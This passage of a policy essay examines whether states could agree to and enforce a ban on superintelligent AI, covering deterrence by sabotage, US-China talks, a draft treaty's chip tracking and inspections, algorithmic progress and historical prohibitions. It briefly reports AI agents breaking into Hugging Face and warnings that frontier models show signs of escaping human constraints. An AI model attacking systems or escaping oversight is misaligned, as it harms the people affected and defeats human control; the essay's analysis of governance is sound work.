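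AI resembles the hard versions of these games because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it. Each slightly stronger model brings a definite gain and a small, disputed addition to the risk. A warning shot may convince states that a danger point exists, but the attack on Hugging Face did little to show where it is. A treaty can set a legal limit instead, such as a compute threshold, so everyone would know what counted as cheating. But crossing a legal limit does not by itself set off a catastrophe, so states' reason to respect it has to come from how other states would respond.

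Unlike these players, states can inspect and punish one another, which should make cooperation easier. But a single state that builds dangerous AI can undo the restraint of all the others, whereas the players' contributions were added together, so a generous player could make up for a stingy one.

### Whether a state that understood the danger would join

Yudkowsky and Soares think the whole problem comes from underestimating *p*. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of their book's online supplement, they argue that leaders who understood the threat would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it, out of fear for their own lives. They accept that a state might gamble if it believed AI had a 95% chance of bringing it great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they think these odds are badly wrong. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in RUSI's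 *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition to ban it globally.

The game supports Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, but the result depends heavily on their premise about the risk. If the risk is 5%, a state that builds alone expects to come out ahead, as they concede. If it is 95%, a state should hold back if it sees even a 1% chance that its rival will too. So they need to show only that states will come to share their view of the risk, not that states can overcome a severe conflict of interest. The evidence about experts, politicians and voters suggests that getting states to share this view would be hard.

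Yudkowsky and Soares's example of North Korea is also less reassuring than they intend. They point out that it flouted international law to develop nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die. With nuclear weapons, a state can build first and be careful afterwards. If they are right about superintelligence, building it is the fatal step, so a state that defied a ban as North Korea did would have no chance to be careful afterwards.

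They would use force as a last resort against a state that remains unconvinced, and they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. An alliance of great powers could probably threaten a small country in this way, but it is much harder to imagine anyone bombing data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia without starting a war between nuclear powers. They add that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough", so they are mostly arguing for a very long pause.

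### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that fear of AI will be enough to restrain states, and rely on states' fear of their rivals. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state trying to build superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. Rivals would therefore wreck the project before it was finished. Every government can foresee this, so none should try. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

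Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalating series of attacks. A state would begin by spying on the developer's staff and facilities. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for instance by making chips fail more often or degrading a training run so that the finished AI performed worse than its makers expected. Next, it could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then to missiles, and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by putting its data centres underground, since underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build and rivals could still use hackers and insiders.

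The great advantage of threatening sabotage is that it could restrain a state that did not fear AI at all, so states would not have to agree about the chance of extinction. Suppose that in the game with a 5% risk, where a lone builder expects to gain 4.5, a state whose project is sabotaged loses 5. If the state thinks its rivals have more than about a 47% chance of wrecking the project, it is better off not starting.

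But sabotage works as a deterrent only if states can find the dangerous project in time and roughly agree on what counts as dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear beforehand how their attacks would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody bombs one that only runs chatbots. In April 2025 they thought MAIM already described the position of the AI superpowers. American companies have nevertheless kept releasing stronger models. Perhaps Beijing does not yet see these as bids for dominance, or doubts that it could get away with an attack.

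MAIM is also a poor substitute for a ban. States would keep improving their AI up to the point where a rival might attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that they compete vigorously in economic and military uses. If algorithmic progress eventually allowed a state to build superintelligence in a modest, hidden facility, its rivals would have no obvious target. Even before then, one misjudged attack could start a war, and states would have to avoid such misjudgements for thousands of years to maintain a plateau.

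They reject a moratorium as "toothless" because militaries want exactly the hazardous abilities it would forbid, and because each side, unable to check on the other, would continue in secret. This is an objection to a treaty without inspections or penalties. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with both, so the two positions are closer than they look. The threat of sabotage could push states into accepting inspections, and a treaty could then specify which projects were banned.

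### Competition and the fear of China

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a more general reason to doubt that states can give up a powerful technology. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he argues that military and economic competition selects among societies somewhat as natural selection does among organisms. Societies that adopt technologies that make them richer and stronger tend to conquer, outgrow or influence the rest, and others copy them to survive. This can happen without anyone wanting it. Even if most states refused a technology, those that accepted it could be running the world a few generations later.

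Japan's rulers made few improvements to their guns during two centuries of peace and near isolation. In 1853 American warships arrived, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. On Dafoe's account, a ban on AI could last only if it covered every state able to compete, or if some power were strong enough to suppress the competition. Selection would not protect anyone from an AI that made its owner stronger for ten years and then killed everybody, because the cautious societies would die too.

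American officials make the same argument about China. "We must stay ahead," the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Bessent thinks that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He attributed any AI-based attack that people see to Chinese models. That is wrong, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform, in July, and America's lead in AI did not prevent it.

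The point about China is a strong argument against a ban by the United States alone. In the game, a state that holds back by itself gets the worst score in the table at any level of risk. But the point is not an argument against states stopping together, which is what most supporters of a ban defend.

It also treats holding back as all or nothing. The United States could slow its development while its lead lasted without letting China overtake it, and meanwhile keep restricting exports of advanced chips. Slowing down would not gain much time if the lead is only months, but it could give China a reason to believe that the United States would stop if China did too, which is the main thing missing above the 9% line.

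### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but nothing they had agreed to by early December 2026 would limit how capable it becomes.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House's summary gave no opening date for the channel and did not define an incident. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in the summit but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that by November the plans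 for the dialogue included sharing methods of testing AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It would also restrict only military uses of AI, so a laboratory could build a superintelligence without breaking it.

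The shared testing methods may matter more. Two states will not stop together while one thinks the risk is 3% and the other 30%, but running the same tests might bring their estimates closer. The incident channel could also help with this if each side used it to report its own near-disasters. It could keep a runaway program from starting a war too, which would be valuable but would not slow development.

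According to Frudd, Trump said on his return that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if the regulations would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A ban on developing stronger AI would almost certainly not meet that condition.

Xi's public position sounds more favourable. He told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear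 in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

The essay is good evidence that people close to the Chinese leadership take the danger seriously, or at least that the Party allows them to say so. It is weaker evidence that China would stop, because a country that is behind in a race can sincerely fear where the race is heading and also hope that talk of danger will slow the leader. China's concrete plans are for supervision. On 3 November its economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Such standards could limit capability if officials refused to approve systems that nobody could control, but the agency did not promise a halt.

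### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

A mistake by the two leaders would also endanger other governments, several of which pressed for restraint at the UN General Assembly in September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

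Guterres's proposal would affect capability most directly, but only by slowing its growth, and he had no power to impose it. The declaration states a principle that would rule out uncontrollable AI if governments enforced it. Countries without a leading developer have one way to enforce it, which Aguirre recommends. They can bar companies that don't meet safety requirements from their markets. A company would take that threat seriously if enough rich countries made it together, but it would have less effect on a military project with no foreign customers.

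Britain wants to turn the principle of human control into an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China. In September, Burnham promised to seek a single set of global principles and standards during Britain's 2027 presidency of the group, according to diena.lt's *JK pirmininkaujant G20 bus dirbama prie DI saugumo standartų*. His proposed agreement is called the Manchester Compact, and its deadline is the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the AI Security Institute will first publish draft technical standards for a G20 meeting in Miami.

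In its letter to Burnham, the institute said it had found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This is an argument for going further than standards. If the Compact required developers to have such evidence before they built those systems, it would effectively ban them until somebody produced it. But developers could report that they had no evidence and carry on building if the Compact only required them to disclose risks and admit evaluators.

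The milder version is much more likely. G20 members adopt declarations by consensus and are not bound by them, so the United States could block a strong text or sign it and do nothing. Burnham himself has said the world cannot wait for the summit.

But even a mild Compact could make a later ban easier if its evaluators gained access to Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. Each government would then have outside evidence of what the other was building. At present, each has to rely mainly on its spies and on what the other side's companies choose to publish.

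## How a ban would be monitored

If two rival states agreed to stop building powerful AI, each would want proof that the other had stopped. Spies and company announcements would not provide enough proof. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring AI development through the chips that train the models. Most later plans for policing a ban start from that idea.

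The most detailed plan is the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher and colleagues believe it would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states implemented it today, but they admit that the political will does not yet exist. They want such a ban, so they may be optimistic about how well it would work. They also wrote in late 2025, and some of their assumptions about AI are already out of date.

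### A coalition led by two states

An Executive Council would run the treaty by consensus, with the United States and China as its only members at first. A Coalition Technical Body would approve training runs, track chips and decide which research to forbid. Its director could change a compute threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

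Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because members could keep their AI chips, under supervision, while the treaty would block nearly all chip sales to non-members. Taiwan is an awkward case because its factories make most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States.

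A council of two can act quickly, but either member can block it. This is a serious flaw in the rules on inspections. A country with good evidence of a secret project could request a "challenge inspection", and the accused country would have 24 hours to open the site. But the council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so China could veto an inspection in China and the United States could veto one in America. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is modelled, avoids this problem: an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft could easily adopt the same rule, though Washington and Beijing might not accept it. (A veto would at least look suspicious, and the other side would probably draw its own conclusions.)

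### Limits on training

Before a training run of between 10<sup>22</sup> operations and 10<sup>24</sup>, the treaty's upper limit, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

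A stricter limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and published the weights of many. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the treaty would let people keep using these models but try to stop them from making large improvements.

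The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition is as hard to test for as those in the American and British bills, but inspectors would not have to test for it, because the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only need to establish how much computing a developer had done.

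### Finding the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, register it and place it in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the treaty's upper limit and how hard the clusters would be to find.

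| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | When states could expect to register it | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Possibly difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

The largest data centres are nearly impossible to hide. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellite images can show the substations and transmission lines that deliver this much power. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might also visit every aluminium smelter, since a smelter uses a similar amount of electricity and a government could secretly convert one into a data centre. But a data centre of this size could break the limit in an afternoon, so inspectors would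 have to watch it continuously.

Small clusters are harder to find but also much slower. The treaty sets its limit at 16 H100s because very few hobbyists could afford that many, and a cluster that size would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The treaty gives states 120 days to register everything, but its drafters expect registering the smallest clusters to take until the second year. An owner who started a forbidden run on the first day might have nearly finished by then.

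*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, concludes that governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and it probably makes most AI chips in only two or three plants. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines those plants need, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips use. China is building its own supply chain, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

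### What chip smuggling shows about tracking

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the results give some idea of how well a government can track them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

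Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. First, it counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports describe as allegedly diverted on their way to legitimate buyers. It scaled this figure up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the total but allowing for anything from 10% to 80%. Second, it estimated sales in China from the number of black-market dealers and the size of their orders. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000, which is fairly good agreement for a secret trade, though both depend on guesses about unobserved activity.

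Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen.

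On 3 December, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the world's largest designer of AI chips, acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. "It's somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer," he said, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). One of those customers, the Singapore-based data-centre company Megaspeed, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025. Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites and cannot account for the other 50,000 or so. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

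Export licences have left a much better record. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, and that none had shipped. Inspectors could start from files like these. But a licence shows who bought a chip, and someone else may be using it. Until November, for example, Chinese developers could legally rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

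On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule intended to close this loophole. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre that they know will give a Chinese company access to computing capacity above a set limit. That limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, nearly fifty times the size of the smallest cluster that the MIRI treaty would require states to register.

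Chip smuggling today somewhat understates how well a treaty would work, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China and the Chinese police have no reason to stop it. Under a treaty, they would have to find the chips. But if Beijing itself cheated, the United States would have to guess about hidden chips, much as Epoch AI does now.

A small error in such a guess could matter. If inspectors found 99% of the smuggled chips, the remaining 6,600 could still reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under two days if somebody brought them together. Matching the training of Grok 4 would take them well over two years. The low threshold is thus useful even if states can't enforce it perfectly, because violators would cross it long before they caught up with the models of 2025.

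### Checking what the chips are doing

The treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so millions of chips would still be running. Inspectors would have to tell whether those chips were running a finished model (inference) or training a new one.

Shavit proposed that developers keep records that inspectors could check. A data centre's operator would declare what its chips had done, and inspectors would re-run a sample of the work to see if they got the same result. If the inspectors could account for nearly all of the chips' time, too little would remain for a forbidden training run. But re-running the work exposes a company's or an army's secrets. Both governments would have to trust the building where it happened, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) call "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

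They think limiting the connections between chips is more promising. In training, chips have to exchange huge amounts of data to keep their copies of the weights in sync, whereas a chatbot's replies are only text. Inspectors could group chips into small sets and connect each set to the outside by a slow cable. The chips could then answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see anyone's code.

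Chips might eventually have better tools built in to report their location or block forbidden work. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop tools that could withstand a hostile government. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they examined were not ready to use. They were still hopeful, because inspectors with full access to a site can often do the same job.

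Such access has precedents. The IAEA watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras, and the United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply but agreed to on-site inspections in the START treaty on nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and inspectors carried out hundreds of visits in its first few years.

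If inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, the treaty would require its owner to switch off the chips. Inspectors could easily check that the chips had no power, but people would lose whatever service they provided. Military data centres would be especially contentious. The treaty allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, but these are also where a government would most likely hide a project.

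### Restricting research

Because better methods can make up for fewer chips, the treaty would restrict research into more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

American and Chinese officials would enforce these restrictions by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Governments might also pay researchers to do other work. From 1994, an international centre funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not be tempted to sell their skills.

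The number of people involved depends on whom officials count. Scher and colleagues think a few hundred people are critical to building the leading models and estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the technical basics.

A government could watch a few thousand people, and a rival would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret project unnoticed. But Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of researchers could explore an entirely different approach to AI on ordinary computers. This is probably the weakest part of the treaty, because inspectors can count the chips in a building but have no comparable way to find an idea.

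It has also become weaker since they wrote it. In August 2025 they thought existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors would not need to know what people used them for. By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work of OpenAI's researchers. If such systems can find better training methods by themselves, interviewing human researchers will miss much of the research. Inspectors would have to monitor what people ask existing models to do, which is much more intrusive than checking for large training runs.

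### Penalties

A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country surrender chips or call for sanctions. If those measures failed, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack or destroy it by force, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but only if it gave up its large clusters and chip-making equipment first.

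These penalties could restrain most countries, but they would be much less credible against the two in charge. If China expelled the inspectors and restarted its data centres, it could have a forbidden model in hours or days, probably before its rivals had agreed on a response. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. That loss would also make the ban harder to accept.

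They also mention kill switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's clusters. These would make withdrawal much less tempting, though a hacker who found a way to use them could do enormous damage.

### How algorithmic progress erodes a threshold

A compute threshold protects people only while dangerous systems need more compute than it allows. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After ten years, developers would need about a thousandth as much, so a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the figure in the American bill, would have to fall to about 10<sup>22</sup> to give the same protection.

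The real rate is probably much faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the compute needed halves every two months.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after three years, starting from 10<sup>25</sup> | Time until the cap must be 10<sup>22</sup> |
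|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10 years |
| 3 times (used by Scher and colleagues) | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6.3 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10<sup>22</sup> | 3 years |
| 60 times (MIRI's high estimate) | 4.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.7 years |

At Epoch AI's rate, the cap would have to fall to 10<sup>15</sup> operations after ten years, which is about what one H100 does in a second. Progress will surely slow before anyone can train a dangerous AI in a second, but even two years at that rate would weaken the treaty. Its upper and lower thresholds are only a hundredfold apart, so a run small enough to need no approval could by then produce what had previously taken 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

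These estimates come from a period when developers were free to use as much compute as they could afford, and a cap might itself slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer (a new design for neural networks) and to a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If most gains are like this, developers who can't build larger models will get less out of new methods.

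However, that study extrapolated from experiments at least 100,000 times smaller than the runs in question. Models also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks improvements in data better explain this. Better data can come from another model's output. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities but took 3% as much compute to train. The treaty would leave today's strongest models in use, so its research restrictions would have to cover the ways developers use them to train smaller ones. MIRI's figure may be too high for a world with a ban, because it measures how fast developers catch up with capabilities others have already reached. Under a ban, nobody would have a more powerful model for them to learn from.

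A research ban would slow the erosion by removing most of the people, money and large experiments that produce new methods. Researchers also could not publish their discoveries, so a method found in one laboratory would not spread to the rest. If the ban made progress ten times slower, the compute needed would fall by about 21% a year instead of tenfold. The cap would then take 30 years instead of three to fall from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup>.

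That might be plenty of time for a pause, but a plateau would need an almost perfect research ban. Even if efficiency improved by just 1% a year, it would improve about 21,000-fold in a millennium. A single H100 could then do in about 13 hours what takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today.

### Surveillance and the Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The lower the threshold, the more people a government has to watch. With a threshold at the level of today's largest models, it could concentrate on a few companies. At 16 H100s, it would also have to watch universities and small businesses, and at one or two, hobbyists as well. If progress continued, home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

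In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far, people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some good and some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a few household materials. Among billions of people, somebody would have wanted to use one, and cities could not have survived for long.

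Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and states can't reliably solve global collective action problems. People's motives also vary so much that some would cause destruction even if they would suffer for it. To survive a black ball like the easy bomb, humanity might need extremely effective policing. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with software that flags suspicious behaviour to human officers. He does not recommend building such a system now, and he recognises that a tyrant could misuse it.

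If anyone could train AI at home, it would resemble the easy bomb, although its makers might not intend any harm. A ban would then fail unless governments watched people about as closely as Bostrom imagines. Someone who thought such surveillance was worse than the risk from AI would have good reason to reject a permanent ban.

Even without cameras on everyone, a ban would give a few officials a lot of power. The United States and China would decide which countries could have AI chips. A government that approves training runs and interviews scientists could declare a critic's work dangerous, or reserve the best existing models for its own police. Rulers who feared that better AI would threaten their position could use the ban to protect themselves. A plateau has no end date, so people could not count on the ban expiring to limit these abuses.

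Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse the treaty, but they think continuing as we are is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict weapons research, and that narrow powers, openness and control by several countries would reduce the risk of misuse.

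The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence would otherwise come soon, as it may well in a world where only a ban can stop it. But shared control provides less protection than it seems, because the American and Chinese governments would have a much stronger interest in catching each other's secret training runs than in protecting each other's dissidents.

A stronger reply to the fear of mass surveillance is that, if a ban were made now, inspectors could concentrate on a few chip plants and the large data centres, where they would learn little about anyone's private life. Companies and universities with smaller clusters would have to register them, but people with home computers would face no inspections. The restrictions on research are more intrusive, but they would affect thousands of specialists rather than whole populations. How long monitoring could stay this limited would depend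 on how well those restrictions worked. If they failed, governments would have to choose between monitoring many more people and letting the ban lapse.

### What this means for adoption

An early ban would be easiest to monitor but hardest to pass. As AI becomes more frightening, more people may support a ban, but by then companies will have sold more chips, and it will take fewer of them to do something dangerous.

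Barnett notes that delay also makes monitoring harder because, once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments have to worry about every small cluster that could run it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a laptop's drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted.

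This is a particular problem for a ban that follows an accident. The accident would give people a reason to stop AI, but the model that caused it would already exist. If the model had stayed on its developer's computers, inspectors might still contain it. If the weights had leaked, a ban could stop people from training anything stronger but might never get rid of the original. An effective ban would be much easier to achieve after a near-accident that developers noticed during testing.

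Intrusive checks probably make a ban less likely to be adopted, since armies, companies and civil libertarians would each have their own reasons to object. American courts might also strike down limits on what scientists can publish. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a restriction was constitutional. But some rulers might find a ban more attractive because it would let them watch people. Their support would help it pass, but would also confirm its critics' fears.

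Governments can make a later ban easier to monitor without committing to one. Barnett recommends that they require new chips to report their location, and that they encourage small customers to rent computing capacity instead of buying chips. Smuggling is prompting some of these measures. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, and members of both parties in Congress want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill.

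These measures would help the United States track chips abroad, but they would not let China inspect what American companies were doing in Texas or Virginia. China would need such inspections before it could trust a ban, and an American official who supports tracking chips to stay ahead of China has no reason to offer them.

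## How long prohibitions last

Even if the United States and China admitted each other's inspectors and a ban held for its first few years, it would have to outlast everyone who signed it to create a plateau. Restrictions that followed accidents are a poor guide to whether a ban could last that long, since most were partial or short. But states and professions have also given things up because of an argument, a treaty or a taboo, and some of those bans have lasted longer.

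### Six prohibitions

Cappelen and colleagues mention the end of slavery, the treaties against chemical weapons and the taboo on cloning as models for an AI ban, but they do not examine how well each has held. The table adds three more.

| Prohibition | Age in 2026 | Worst breach | What people gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery and the slave trade | 219 years, from Britain's ban on the trade | Nazi Germany's use of roughly 13 million forced labourers | A great deal |
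| Spread of nuclear weapons | 56 years | North Korea, which left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006 | Potentially a lot, though many states had an ally's bombs to rely on |
| Biological weapons | 51 years | The secret Soviet programme | Little |
| Chemical weapons | 29 years (101 for the ban on using them) | Syria's attacks on its own people | Little |
| Human cloning | 29 years | None known | Very little so far |
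| Heritable gene editing | 29 years | He Jiankui's three edited children | Little so far |

Abolition is the only one of these prohibitions that clearly required large sacrifices. Parliament outlawed the slave trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that about 5,000 Britons died in this effort and that it cost Britain 1.8% of national income a year, counting higher sugar prices and lost trade as well as warships. The navy freed about 150,000 people from captured ships, but traders still took roughly three million more across the Atlantic. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it eight years later. Mauritania, the last country to abolish slavery, did so in 1981. These failures did not defeat the aim, because each person freed was a gain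 whatever happened elsewhere.

Abolition also left no slaveholders to oppose it. Few people stood to make money from bringing slavery back, and the freed people and their descendants would have fought its return. A ban on AI would shrink the industry that lobbies against it, but new people could come to want the technology at any time, and the people the ban had saved could not know that it had saved them.

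The biological weapons treaty, in force since 1975, is the most worrying precedent. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, which was fairly easy for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the treaty and then greatly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. The treaty survived because nobody used the weapons in a war. A secret AI project of that size, with that much time, could have finished what it set out to build. (The treaty had no inspections, though, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would have plenty.)

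Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925 and their possession in a convention that took effect in 1997. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It kept using chlorine and sarin afterward. Other members did not rearm in response, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles. These weapons are of limited use to armies because masks and suits protect trained soldiers fairly well.

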